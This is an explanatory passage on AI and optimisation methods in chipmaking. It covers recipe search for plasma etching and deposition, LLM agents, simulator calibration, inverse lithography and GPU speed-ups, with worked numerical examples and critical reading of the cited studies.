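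Suppose engineers want to reduce the error in a hole's width by changing only the wafer temperature, which can't go below 20 °C. Before any trial, they expect an error of about 30 nm with a standard deviation of 10 nm. A trial at 20 °C then gives an error of 20 nm. The model assumes that the results at two temperatures d degrees apart have a correlation of

**k = exp(−d²/2ℓ²)**

where ℓ is the distance over which results stay similar, 10 degrees in this example. For any other temperature, the model then gives

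**predicted error = 30 + k(20 − 30)**

**uncertainty = 10√(1 − k²)**

At 20 °C, k is 1, so the prediction equals the measured 20 nm and the uncertainty is zero. Far from 20 °C, k approaches 0, and the prediction returns to 30 nm with an uncertainty of 10 nm.

The algorithm next tries the setting with the lowest value of

**predicted error − κ × uncertainty**

This rule is called the lower confidence bound, and κ is a number that the engineers choose.

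| Temperature | Predicted error | Uncertainty | Score with κ = 1 | Score with κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 21.2 nm | 4.7 nm | 16.5 | 11.8 |
| 28 °C | 22.7 nm | 6.9 nm | **15.9** | 9.0 |
| 33 °C | 25.7 nm | 9.0 nm | 16.7 | **7.6** |
| 40 °C | 28.6 nm | 9.9 nm | 18.7 | 8.8 |

With κ = 1 the algorithm picks 28 °C, fairly close to the trial that went well. With κ = 2 it picks 33 °C, where the result is more uncertain and so could be much better.

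The method works less well with 11 settings. A recipe's correlation with the nearest trial is 0.61 if the two differ by one ℓ in a single setting, but only 0.004 if they differ by one ℓ in all 11. After a few dozen trials, the model's predictions therefore still carry almost no information about most recipes, and the algorithm searches almost at random.

### The Lam Research game

Lam ran the competition on a simulator instead of real wafers, having adjusted the simulator until it qualitatively reproduced real etching data. Players submitted batches of one or more recipes and received the six measurements and a cross-sectional picture of each hole. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000, and each batch cost another $1,000 for running the tool. These costs excluded the players' time. Random guessing was very unlikely to work, because only about one of 35,000 random recipes (0.003%) met the target.

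Six process engineers with PhDs took part, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. In 95% of their choices, they changed only one or two settings at a time. All of them improved quickly at first, then struggled to meet the last requirements at the same time. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones for the same progress, and the best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000. At the engineers' average of four recipes a batch, that would pay for 84 recipes in 21 batches.

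The researchers then ran three Bayesian optimisation algorithms 100 times each, starting from 32 random recipes. They stopped each run once it had cost as much as the best engineer's. The algorithm with a linear model never beat the engineer, the one that compares where good and bad recipes cluster won twice, and the one with a Gaussian process and the lower confidence bound won 11 times, for a total of 13 wins in 300 runs. When the researchers let one losing run continue, it reached the target at $739,000.

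The rules put the algorithms at some disadvantage. They submitted one recipe per batch, so each recipe after the random start cost $2,000, compared with about $1,250 for the engineers. At the engineers' price, an algorithm could have tested about 57 recipes after its random start instead of 36, which would have helped but probably would not have closed such a large gap. The algorithms also did not use the pictures, and they had to beat the best of six people, whose single run may have been lucky.

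The researchers then had the best engineer start developing the recipe and an algorithm finish it. They tried five handover points, labelled A to E, and ran each of the three algorithms 100 times from each point. At A, the earliest, the algorithms cost less than the engineer's $105,000 in only 20 to 43% of runs. All three did best at C, where the Gaussian process algorithm had a median cost of $52,000, including what the engineer had spent.

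A plot of total cost against the amount of expert data is V-shaped. Up to point C, the expert's results reduce the cost of the algorithm's trials by more than they cost to collect. After C, the expert is fine-tuning, which the algorithm does better because it can change many settings at once. Each further recipe the expert tests adds cost without helping the algorithm much. Kanarik and colleagues expect the rising side of the V to make up most of the curve when a process needs only retuning, for example when engineers match two chambers, so an algorithm could take over almost at once.

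The expert gave the algorithm data and a narrower range for each setting. Within these ranges, 0.27% of random recipes met the target, 90 times the share in the full range. Random guessing within them would have beaten the expert about 13% of the time, slightly more often than the best algorithm did in the full range. Much of the expert's contribution was therefore to rule out unpromising recipes.

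Halving the cost doesn't necessarily halve the time. Suppose the expert had handed over after spending $20,000 (a hypothetical figure), enough for 16 recipes in 4 batches. The remaining $32,000 would pay for 16 batches of one recipe each, so the combined run would take 20 rounds of etching and measuring, compared with 21 for the expert alone.

A fab also can't find the best handover point as the researchers did, by running and comparing 1,500 games. The game left out much of what makes real trials hard to interpret, such as differences between incoming wafers and drift in the tool, because these would have obscured the comparison. The result is good evidence about who should choose the recipes at each stage of a search like this one, but it doesn't establish that a fab would save half.

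### A claim to need only five trials

Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025) report in *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* that their method found an etch recipe in 5 iterations, compared with at least 20 for Lam's combined approach and 84 for a senior engineer. One author works at Lam and also helped run the game.

The method uses two neural networks. The first, an emulator, learns to predict the etch result from the recipe. The second learns to generate a recipe from the desired result. It first trains against the emulator, which doesn't require running the machine. It then trains against the machine itself. The machine runs each recipe the network generates, and training adjusts the network to reduce the gap between the result and the target.

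The experiments used a simulated machine and artificial data. Gu and colleagues took the figures for Lam and the engineer from the 2023 study, so the three counts don't come from the same test. The count of five also leaves out the data needed to train the emulator, which would come from wafers on a real process.

Adjusting the network in the last stage also requires knowing how much each result changes when each setting changes, which is harder to find on real hardware. A program can calculate this for a simulated machine. On a real tool, engineers would have to measure it with one extra trial per setting, so five iterations would take 60 trials. They could estimate it from the emulator instead, but then the emulator's errors would affect the search.

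A further test, on film deposition, is weak evidence because the targets were loose, with any thickness from 100 to 2,000 nm at the centre of the wafer counted as a success. The approach may well help a fab that already has plenty of data from a similar process, but there is no good evidence yet that it beats having an expert start the development and an algorithm finish it.

### Language-model agents on deposition tools

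Unlike these optimisers, LLM agents can start from a request in words and write the recipe themselves. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) reviews tests of this on atomic layer deposition, a way of growing very thin films. The tool lets in a gas that reacts with the surface until no free sites remain, then flushes the chamber, lets in a second gas and flushes again. Each cycle adds a small, repeatable amount of material.

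One test used the software interface of a real laboratory reactor. An AI agent received the reactor's list of gas channels and 30 requests, such as growing ten cycles of alumina, and had to work out which gases to use. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents scored 0.39 with GPT-3.5, 0.72 with GPT-4o and 0.96 with o3, OpenAI models released over about two and a half years. The test scored whether the command was right, not the quality of a film. Across the models, agents did worse on processes that are rare in the literature and on chemistry that looks wrong at first, such as using an oxidising gas to grow a pure metal.

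In another test, agents had to find the shortest gas doses that still give full growth. It ran only on a virtual tool, with five processes and ten runs per condition. The agents almost always reported success, and growth per cycle was close to its maximum. But the dose times varied widely, even between runs from the same starting point.

An unnecessarily long dose wastes tool time, though it doesn't harm the film. Suppose a film needs 300 cycles of 4 seconds each, or 20 minutes. Adding an unnecessary 0.4 seconds to each cycle increases the total to 22 minutes. If this tool were the bottleneck, the fab would lose 9% of its output, so an agent that stops at the first satisfactory recipe could be expensive.

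Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) went further in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* and ran an agent's recipes on a real laboratory machine. The machine made X-ray mirrors, not chips, by sputtering, in which ions from a plasma knock atoms off a block of material and the atoms settle on the sample. Each mirror had 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, and each pair had to be 6.85 nm thick. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 for all the scored mirrors, got deposition rates from the laboratory's records and calculated how long to deposit each layer.

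| Mirror | Ruthenium time | Carbon time | Thickness of a pair | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3 s | 133.4 s | 8.25 nm | 20.5% |
| 2 | 31.3 s | 133.4 s | 8.19 nm | 19.6% |
| 3 | 37.3 s | 103.6 s | 6.70 nm | 2.26% |
| 4 | 43.3 s | 103.0 s | 6.80 nm | 0.79% |

The first two mirrors were about 20% too thick because carbon was arriving roughly 30% faster than the laboratory's records indicated. The close agreement between them showed that the error was systematic. The agent then fitted a simple rule to the measured layers:

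**thickness = rate × (time − 6.07 seconds)**

At the new deposition rates of 0.0472 nm per second for ruthenium and 0.0552 nm per second for carbon, the deposition times for the third mirror should have given 1.47 nm of ruthenium and 5.38 nm of carbon, or 6.85 nm in total. The mirror came out slightly thin because it had too little ruthenium, so the agent lengthened the ruthenium deposition time for the fourth.

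The sample is small, with four mirrors and only two corrections. Three earlier mirrors that people made with identical timing differed by 1.7%, so the improvement from 2.26% to 0.79% could be partly luck. Penkov and colleagues planned to deposit a mirror using a human-written recipe for comparison but never did. Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, a conflict of interest disclosed in the study.

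The task was also far easier than the Lam etch. The agent mainly had to adjust two durations, and nearly all the error came from one wrong rate, so an engineer could have made the same correction with a calculator. The novelty is that an agent wrote working recipes in the machine's own language and then used measurements to improve them. People still loaded the samples, took the measurements and amended the agent's instructions seven times. The agent also failed to correct a base layer of ruthenium, keeping the same deposition time after measurements had shown that the layer was a third too thin.

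The study also describes problems with the laboratory's records with unusual candor. The best earlier mirror had no recipe file or machine log. One data file was attached to the wrong sample, and some recorded values came from analyses that later ones contradicted. A separate LLM session had to sort through the records before the agent could start. Process data is therefore scarce partly because records are missing or unreliable, and better software could help with that without any new wafers.

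### Simulators that learn from wafers or from other simulators

A trustworthy simulator would let engineers try thousands of recipes without using wafers. But physics-based simulators contain quantities that engineers can't measure directly on the tool, such as the number of ions reaching the bottom of a hole, so they have to adjust these values until the simulated shapes match real ones.

*Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators* (Jia, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to help adjust a simulator to match real trenches. The Bosch process digs deep trenches in silicon by alternating short etches with a gas that coats the walls, and chipmakers use it to make vertical connections between stacked chips. The researchers compared simulated trenches with microscope cross-sections of real ones and searched for the values of eight unknown quantities that gave the closest match. They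 simulated six candidate sets of values in each of ten rounds. An error score of 1 means the simulation is off by 10% in depth and 2° in wall angle.

| Source of the candidates | Error after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Random changes | 1.858 |
| Random changes and a statistical model of earlier simulations | 0.974 |
| Random changes and an LLM | 0.772 |
| All three | 0.400 |

The LLM helped most in the early rounds, when the statistical model had too few simulations to learn from. Each variant ran once from the same random seed, so the order of the two middle rows is uncertain, but the advantage over random changes alone is large.

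The calibrated simulator's depth predictions were off by 2.5% on average for one recipe and 0.8% for another, measured on trenches left out of the fitting. The error before calibration was over 80%, so almost any fitted method would look good by comparison. A smooth curve through the measured depths would be a harder baseline to beat, because depth depends mostly on the number of etch cycles. The average error in wall angle was about 0.85°, which isn't impressive because all the real walls were within about 2° of vertical.

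The calibration needed about ten real cross-sections. The error on new trenches was 1.461 with six cross-sections, 0.375 with ten, and still 0.317 with fourteen. Each calibration also covered only one recipe, in which the gas flows and powers stayed fixed and only the number of cycles and the width of the opening changed. The calibrated simulator can therefore predict a deeper trench made with the same recipe, but the study doesn't test whether it can predict the results of a new recipe, as engineers looking for one would need it to.

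Machine learning can also replace a slow simulator with a fast network. Lam's physics-based simulator for the game took up to ten minutes per recipe on 16 processor cores. The learned emulator that Gu and colleagues describe could take over such calculations. *EPreNet* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents another, which predicts the whole shape of an etched trench as it deepens. It produces one picture in 39 milliseconds, while the ordinary simulation takes about 1,300 seconds. Its predicted depth differs from the simulated depth by 1.6% on average.

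That comparison greatly overstates the saving in normal use. Each simulation produces 20 pictures, and the network needs the first 10 to predict the other 10. For a new recipe, engineers would still have to run roughly the first half of the slow simulation, so the total time would fall by about half. Simulating the 918 recipes used to train and test the network also took 331 hours of computing.

The accuracy figure measures the network's agreement with the simulator rather than with real wafers. On a standard measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical, the network scored 0.992 on simulated trenches and about 0.93 on cleaned-up microscope images of real ones. A network trained on a simulator also learns the simulator's errors, so it reduces computing time but not the number of wafers needed to check its predictions.

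None of these newer systems has run on a production tool. Gu and colleagues worked entirely in simulation, and Penkov and colleagues used a laboratory machine. The tests of atomic layer deposition used a laboratory tool's interface and a virtual tool. Jia and colleagues searched on a simulator with measurements from real etched silicon. Lu and colleagues trained their system on simulations and made only a first check against real images.

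### Can a language model replace the expert's experience?

The algorithms in the Lam game lost because they started with no information about plasmas. LLMs are trained on textbooks and papers about plasma etching, so an LLM could do the rough tuning and a Bayesian algorithm the fine-tuning. Kanarik and colleagues anticipated something similar when they wrote that an algorithm with a good statistical prior, an initial estimate of which recipes will work, might compete with a human expert.

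There is decent evidence that LLMs make good first guesses. In *Prior or Feedback?*, Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026) asked an LLM to choose training settings for neural networks that solve physics equations. Its first choice, made before it saw any results, ranked near the top of a pool of random choices. The LLM also beat Bayesian optimisation in nearly every comparison. The early gains in the Bosch calibration also support this, although the researchers had put some rules about the process into the prompt and so supplied part of the knowledge themselves.

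It is less clear how well LLMs learn from results. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025), researchers shuffled the experimental results before showing them to an LLM agent. The agent did no worse, which means it was relying on prior knowledge. Newer models seem better at using results. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) reports that every LLM tested on genetic screens did worse without the results, though a model trained specifically to choose experiments outperformed them all. Chan and Mora Jimenez found that swapping the scores of earlier trials changed the LLM's next choice in every case they tested.

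Feedback can change an LLM's choices without improving them. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) found no detectable advantage in giving an LLM repeated feedback over asking it for a single recommendation on biological assays where few measurements were allowed. This doesn't prove that the two are equally good, but it is a reason for caution about using LLMs to fine-tune recipes, where each choice has to build on small differences between earlier results.

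All four of these studies concern biology or machine learning rather than etching. LLMs' knowledge of etching probably has more gaps, because chipmakers keep their best recipes secret and little has been published on new materials. In the tests on atomic layer deposition, agents did worse on rare processes. The most convincing test would be to have a current LLM play the Lam game, with and without a Bayesian algorithm taking over for the final stage. Lam is best placed to run this test because the simulator is proprietary.

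The strengths of the two methods suggest combining them. Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *La Agente Óptima*, built an agent that sets up a Bayesian optimisation, leaves the routine choices to it, and steps in when something goes wrong or the plan needs changing. On a real chemistry platform, the agent raised the yield of a reaction from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments over five days. In another run, it detected and corrected a faulty measurement that an ordinary optimiser would have treated as real.

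Möller and colleagues also describe an earlier search for a catalyst, with 25 quantities to adjust, in which an LLM stuck to a narrow set of mixtures. A team of experts, also limited to 160 experiments, explored more widely and found a better catalyst. Prior knowledge can therefore make a search worse if the best recipe is unusual.

### What better knowledge would save

An LLM only as good as Lam's expert would not reduce the $52,000 cost, because it would have to run and measure the same recipes the expert did. It would save engineers' time, which the game didn't count as a cost. In the catalyst search, people spent 34.7 hours thinking about 160 experiments, while the agent spent about one hour.

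To save wafers, the LLM would have to be better than the expert at rough tuning. If it immediately named a region close to the target, it could remove most of the expert's share of the cost. With the invented handover at $20,000, the total would fall from $52,000 to at best $32,000, the cost of the 16 recipes in the fine-tuning stage. The LLM might also reduce the number of recipes in that stage by choosing better ones, but that depends on its ability to learn from results.

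Some measurements near the target would still be necessary. Chambers differ slightly, and general knowledge isn't enough to determine the state of a particular chamber on a given day. The sputtering agent started with rates from the same laboratory's records but was still off by 20% until somebody measured a mirror.

The game scored only the shape of a single hole. After finding a recipe that meets the target, engineers in a fab still have to check holes from the centre of the wafer to its rim, repeat the recipe on many wafers, and run it in every chamber that will use it. They also have to confirm that the finished chips work, which takes 16 weeks per attempt in the reference factory.

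Even a saving of $50,000 per recipe is small for a company developing a leading-edge process, so time matters more. If a missing recipe delays the start of production in the reference factory, finding it a week sooner adds about 63,000 good dies, once. If other recipes are also late, finding this one sooner adds nothing until they are ready.

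## Computing the mask patterns for lithography

Engineers can test most of a mask pattern on a computer, whereas they have to try an etch recipe on real wafers. Physicists understand the optics of a lithography machine well enough to calculate roughly what a mask will print before anyone makes it. Faster computers and better algorithms therefore help more directly here than with most other jobs in a fab.

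### Why the print differs from the mask

Light spreads when it meets a small pattern, and finer patterns spread it over wider angles. The machine's optics collect light only up to a certain angle, so the finest details of the mask never reach the wafer. Corners print rounded, the ends of lines shrink back, and an isolated line prints at a different width from an identical line in a dense group. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancements and challenges in inverse lithography technology*, call these distortions the optical proximity effect, because they depend on the surrounding shapes.

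The narrowest line that a machine can print in a dense pattern has a width of

**R = k₁λ/NA**

Here λ is the wavelength, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide an angle the optics collect. Better mask computation can improve only k₁, which depends on the mask, the light source's shape and the resist.

Better masks can improve resolution only slightly on the older machines. Yang and colleagues give a resolution of 38 nm for ASML's 2004 machine, which has a wavelength of 193 nm and an NA of 1.35, so its k₁ is 0.27. The optical minimum for evenly spaced lines in a single exposure is 0.25, so even a perfect mask would only improve the resolution to 36 nm. An EUV machine with an NA of 0.33 prints 13 nm lines at a k₁ of 0.32. The optics could allow 10 nm lines, but random variation in the exposure becomes a serious problem before that limit.

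Most of the value of mask computation therefore comes from getting all the shapes in a complicated layout to print correctly at once.

### From correction tables to inverse lithography

Optical proximity correction (OPC) deliberately distorts the mask pattern so that the printed pattern matches the intended design. The earliest version used tables of rules, such as how far to extend the end of a line of a given width. These tables worked for sparse patterns at the 250 and 180 nm generations but became too large and costly as features shrank.

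Model-based correction, which chipmakers first used in 2001, replaces the tables with a simulation. One common version cuts the edges of every shape into short segments, simulates the print, and measures the edge placement error, the distance between each printed edge and its intended position. It then moves the segments and simulates again.

Suppose one edge prints 6 nm out of place, and moving it by 1 nm on the mask (measured at wafer scale) moves the printed edge by 1.5 nm. If a program moves the mask edge by half the remaining error each time, the error falls from 6 nm to 1.5 nm and then to about 0.4 nm. This feedback works like run-to-run control. But moving one edge also changes the light that reaches its neighbours, so the program needs many rounds before all the edges settle.

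Correction software also adds assist features, which are bars too thin to print. Bars beside an isolated line make that part of the mask diffract light more like a dense pattern, which improves the line's image.

Inverse lithography technology (ILT) divides the mask into pixels and searches for the pattern that would print the intended shape. In the earliest version, from 1981, a program flipped pixels at random and kept the changes that improved the image. Modern programs calculate which way to change each pixel. The resulting masks often have unintuitive curved shapes, and they print more accurately and tolerate larger errors in focus and dose than masks from ordinary OPC.

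The main drawback of ILT is the amount of calculation it requires. Dividing the reference chip's 8 square centimetres into pixels 5 nm wide gives 32 trillion pixels for a single mask. Curved shapes are also hard to write onto a mask, although newer mask writers that use many electron beams at once have made this easier. Three companies, including Intel, had announced full-chip use of ILT by 2010, but Yang and colleagues describe it as mainly a way to repair hotspots, the places where a pattern prints badly.

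### The model and the error

The simulation starts with the optical image:

**I = Σ μᵢ |hᵢ ⊗ M|²**

M is the mask, and hᵢ ⊗ M is the mask blurred by a pattern hᵢ, called a kernel. Because the light source has a certain width, the model adds up several blurred copies with weights μᵢ. The result, I, is the brightness at each point of the wafer. The kernels depend on the machine, not the mask, so the program can calculate them once and reuse them.

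Next, the model converts brightness into a resist pattern:

**Z = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(I − t)))**

Z is close to 1 where the light has exposed the resist and close to 0 where it hasn't. The threshold t is the brightness at which Z equals 0.5, and a sets how sharply the resist responds. With t = 0.30 and a = 50, a brightness of 0.35 gives a Z of 0.92, and a brightness of 0.25 gives 0.08.

The program then compares Z with the intended pattern at every pixel and adds up the squared differences:

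**F = Σ (Z − Z_target)²**

Inverse lithography searches for the mask with the smallest error, F. Suppose a pixel that the light should expose has a brightness of 0.28. Its Z is 0.27, and it adds 0.53 to F. Raising the brightness to 0.32 raises Z to 0.73 and cuts the pixel's contribution to 0.07.

Real resist switches more abruptly than this smooth curve, but the curve lets the program calculate for every mask pixel whether more or less light would reduce F. With a hard threshold, a tiny change to one part of the mask would usually leave the simulated print unchanged, which wouldn't show how to adjust that part. After each calculation, the program changes all the pixels slightly and calculates again.

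A mask that prints perfectly at one focus and dose may print badly when either drifts. The process window is the range of focus and dose settings over which a pattern still prints acceptably. To widen it, the program can add up the errors for several combinations of focus and dose and minimise the total. Five combinations need roughly five times as much simulation as one. A fab with faster computers can therefore get the same mask sooner or a more tolerant mask in the same time.

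### Where neural networks fit in

The equation for the optical image treats the mask as a flat stencil. Below the 45 nm generation, this approximation is too crude because light also interacts with the thickness of the mask. An exact simulation solves Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, and takes far too long for a large area. Researchers train neural networks on small examples from the exact simulation and use the networks for the rest. Yang and colleagues describe one network, TEMPO, that predicts the image at different heights in the resist up to 1,170 times faster than rigorous simulation. Another, LithoGAN, predicts the resist pattern from the mask without calculating the optical image.

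Networks can also predict how far etching will shift an edge after the resist has developed. In one study that Yang and colleagues cite, the errors were below 2 nm for simple lines and below 4 nm for two-dimensional layouts. An error of 4 nm is almost a third of a 13 nm line's width, so that accuracy wouldn't be enough for the finest EUV layers.

An optimiser that uses a neural network to evaluate masks may select one because the network wrongly predicts a low error. A network that is accurate on ordinary masks can therefore be much less accurate on those the optimiser selects, so engineers need to check the final mask with a rigorous simulation.

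Using a network to start the calculation is safer. In 2024, NVIDIA described a workflow in which generative AI proposes a nearly finished inverse mask and conventional physics-based methods complete it. If the proposal is poor, the physics-based stage takes longer but can still correct it. NVIDIA claims this doubles the speed compared with its GPU software alone. If so, the physics-based stage still takes half the original time, and a faster network would not increase the speedup beyond a factor of two.

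### How a 40-fold speed-up becomes 50%

Many of the speed-ups in this field come from moving calculations to GPUs, with or without a neural network, and the published figures vary widely. NVIDIA claims that cuLitho, its library for these calculations, speeds up inverse lithography 40 times. *Nvidia Tackles Chipmaking Process, Claims 40X Speed Up with cuLitho* (Tom's Hardware) reported NVIDIA's claim that the time per mask would fall from several weeks to eight hours. Synopsys, which sells correction software, made a more cautious promise at the time, a reduction "from weeks to days" (Thakar, 2023, *Accelerating Computational Lithography and Chip Design with NVIDIA*). In 2026, NVIDIA reported a gain of 20–50% at TSMC.

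In a post on 3 November 2026, NVIDIA claimed that cuLitho made key simulation tasks in Calibre, Siemens's mask software, up to 17 times faster, according to *英伟达称 AI 重塑芯片工厂*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Siemens had described its use of GPUs in March, in *From data to domain expertise*, but gave no such figure. NVIDIA's claim covers the best result on some tasks, not the time to finish a mask.

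Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, shows how much a faster part speeds up the whole:

**overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)**

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that was sped up, and s is how many times faster that part now runs. If the Siemens tasks took 40% of the job's time, making them 17 times faster would make the whole job 1.6 times faster.

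| Share of the job that speeds up | 17 times faster | 40 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 9.4 | 13.6 | 20.0 |

When the calculation takes up a small share of the total time, that share matters much more than the speed-up. At 40%, even an instant calculation is hardly better than one that is 17 times faster.

Several of Siemens's other figures also cover single steps, such as rasterisation, which turns the geometric shapes of a layout into pixels. In *Why a GPU rasterizer matters for computational lithography*, Hegazy, Taher and Hammouda call this step a bottleneck on ordinary processors. Siemens reports in its blog on *computational lithography* that a GPU rasterises right-angled shapes 290 times faster and curved ones 45 times faster. It also claims a speed-up of up to 37 times for checking whether a mask shop can make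 the curved shapes.

Suppose a mask takes 100 hours to compute: 60 for simulation, 10 for rasterising, 10 for checking and 20 for everything else. Making simulation 17 times faster, rasterising 45 times faster and checking 37 times faster would cut the total to 24 hours, about a quarter of the original. The other work would take 20 of those hours. Speeding up rasterising by 290 times instead of 45 would save only another 11 minutes.

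Amdahl's law could explain TSMC's modest gain. If cuLitho made 17 to 34% of the job run 40 times as fast, the whole job would run 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast. Cost is another likely reason, because NVIDIA compares the two systems at the same cost of ownership. If a GPU server works nine times as fast as an ordinary one but costs six times as much to buy and run, a fixed budget gets 1.5 times as much work done. The percentage is also ambiguous, since cutting the time by 50% would double the speed rather than increase it by 50%.

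The smaller figure is probably more useful for a fab, since it comes from a real customer and accounts for cost. It still matters commercially, because mask computation is a large and growing expense and chipmakers besides TSMC are moving this work to GPUs. Samsung and SK hynix run Calibre and other chip software on servers with NVIDIA processors, according to I-Connect007.

### VPEvolve, an agent that edits correction recipes

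Correction software follows instructions in a file that engineers call a recipe, although it controls a program rather than a production tool. According to *VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the general settings may take only a few dozen lines, but local rules for patterns that printed badly can add thousands or tens of thousands more. A rule that fixes one of these hotspots can interact with older rules or create a new problem elsewhere, and the reasons for past edits are scattered across code and logs.

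In VPEvolve, an LLM agent edits the recipe. The agent reads process manuals, the layout around each error and the results of earlier trials. It then changes a general setting, adds a local rule or runs a diagnostic test. Calibre corrects the mask and simulates the print. The system keeps the new recipe only if it improves the result without breaking certain limits. After each trial, the same LLM interprets the outcome and updates a collection of written lessons, each with references to the trials that support or contradict it. The LLM itself, Qwen3.6-27B, doesn't change.

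The test used 20 windows from layouts based on FreePDK45, a free design kit for a 45 nm process. Ten windows came from the layer that forms the transistor gates and ten from the first layer of metal wiring. Each measured 10 by 10 micrometres, plus a margin. The agent had ten trials per window to reduce the worst edge placement error without raising either the average error or the sensitivity to focus and dose by more than 2%.

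| Method | Worst error, gates | Worst error, metal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 18.3 nm | 22.1 nm |
| Bayesian optimisation | 17.9 nm | 21.8 nm |
| ReAct, the best rival agent | 16.5 nm | 17.8 nm |
| VPEvolve without accumulated lessons | 8.1 nm | 16.1 nm |
| VPEvolve | 5.4 nm | 15.7 nm |

These figures are averages over ten windows. The improvement on the gate layer is large, and VPEvolve improved the recipe for every window, compared with only 30% for Bayesian optimisation. Bayesian optimisation could adjust only the settings that researchers had chosen in advance, and, as in the etching game, it started with no expert knowledge, so ten trials were very few.

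Learning during the trials explains only a small part of VPEvolve's advantage, though. The version without accumulated lessons achieved 79% of the improvement on the gate layer and 93% on the metal layer. The instructions, manuals and layout tools that Li and colleagues gave the agent probably matter more. The researchers also continued from the same halfway recipes with either VPEvolve's lessons or those of a more general method. VPEvolve's lessons were better by 0.2 nm on the gate layer and 0.4 nm on the metal layer, but both confidence intervals include zero.

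Li and colleagues also tried six other LLMs, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, and surprisingly, all six ended with larger worst errors than Qwen, on average, on both layers. They had switched off reasoning for Claude and GPT, which may have hurt those two. They may also have tuned the system to Qwen while developing it.

A production recipe would be a much harder test. The starting recipe was poor, with errors of around 20 nm on a 45 nm process, and a single trial cut the median error on the gate layer to 8.4 nm. The agent also produced a separate recipe for each window, while a fab needs one that works across a whole layer. The work did not include making a mask or printing a wafer, and the 20 windows together cover 2,000 square micrometres, while the reference chip is 400,000 times larger.

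The results also don't show a wider process window. VPEvolve improved the print at the ideal settings, but the print's measured variation with focus and dose rose by 1.6% on the gate layer, which used up part of the allowance for variation. On the metal layer, the variation barely changed.

Longer searches seem to help. In a 100-trial run on one metal window, with a different LLM, the worst error fell from 12.5 nm after 57 trials to 10.9 nm at the end. Trials like these need computing time but no wafers, so a faster simulator would allow more of them.

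### Random variation in EUV exposure

The optical model calculates an average brightness, but like the electrons in an inspection microscope, photons arrive at random. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes*, give the average number that reaches an area A as

**N = DAλ/(hc)**

D is the dose (the light energy per unit area), h is Planck's constant and c is the speed of light. The energy of one photon is hc/λ, so the formula divides the total energy by the energy of a photon. An EUV photon carries 92 electronvolts, about 14 times as much as a photon from a 193 nm machine, so the same dose contains about a fourteenth as many photons.

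At a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, about 20 EUV photons arrive per square nanometre. A square 20 nm wide receives about 8,200. If the resist absorbs a fifth of them, about 1,630 take part in the exposure. By the same square-root rule as for electrons, the relative noise is

**1/√1,630 ≈ 2.5%**

Variation of 2.5% can ruin a chip because a chip has billions of features. Suppose a die has 10 billion contact holes of this size, and a hole fails to open if it absorbs at least 15% fewer photons than average. That shortfall is six standard deviations, which would affect about one hole in a billion if the noise follows a normal distribution. Each die would average about ten closed holes, so almost no die would work.

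Raising the dose from 30 to 41 millijoules lowers the noise to 2.1%, so 15% is then seven standard deviations. The expected number of closed holes falls from ten per die to about 0.01. These counts are illustrative, because the resist's chemistry adds more randomness and real failures don't exactly follow a normal distribution.

The extra dose lengthens the exposure because the light source has limited power. If exposure takes up half of the scanner's time on each wafer, a 36% higher dose makes the whole pass 18% longer. When the EUV scanners limit the fab's output, the fab would finish 15% fewer wafers.

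Smaller features make the problem worse. Wu and colleagues report that gates and vias (the vertical connections between layers) have half the area at nodes below 3 nm that they had at 5 nm. At the same dose, they receive half the photons, which means 41% more noise, and the fab would have to double the dose to compensate. The newest EUV machines, with an NA of 0.55, also have a smaller depth of focus, so they need thinner resist, which absorbs fewer photons.

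No mask can cancel this noise, because the photons land differently at every exposure, but a better mask can reduce how far the noise shifts the edges of printed lines. An edge lies where the brightness crosses the resist's threshold. If the brightness changes by 10% per nanometre there, noise of 2.5% shifts the edge by 0.25 nm. If a better mask raises this to 12.5% per nanometre, the same noise shifts the edge by only 0.2 nm.

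A better mask could also reduce the number of closed contact holes. If it let each hole tolerate losing 17.5% of its photons instead of 15%, the limit would be seven standard deviations away at the original dose. That would prevent as many closed holes as the 36% higher dose, without slowing the scanner. This is the strongest argument for using more computing to design masks, although the extra tolerance available depends on the pattern and the quality of the existing mask.

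### From a finished calculation to finished wafers

After the mask pattern is computed, a mask shop still has to write the mask, inspect it and repair any defects. Suppose the first mask for a new chip takes two weeks to compute and one week to make, and the wafers then take 16 weeks. Computing the mask overnight cuts the total from 19 weeks to about 17. If the reference factory's tools would otherwise have stood idle, this produces a one-time gain of about 120,000 good dies.

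The calculations for later layers often cause no delay, because the fab can start the wafers when the first masks are ready. An advanced wafer takes slightly over a day per layer, so a company that can compute one mask a day will roughly keep up with its wafers. Semiconductor Engineering's *Speeding up computational lithography with the power and parallelism of GPUs* similarly reports that users ask for a computation time of less than a day with reasonable resources. Going from a day to an hour would help much less, except when a hotspot turns up on the first wafers and engineers need a corrected mask quickly.

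Speeding up mask calculations or other fab simulations doesn't translate directly into more chips. An article on the Russian site ixbt.com about NVIDIA's newest simulation libraries warns that a faster simulation doesn't proportionally increase yield or factory output, and isn't necessarily more accurate (*Nvidia ускорит расчёты взаимодействий атомов и молекул на GPU для производства чипов* (2026)).

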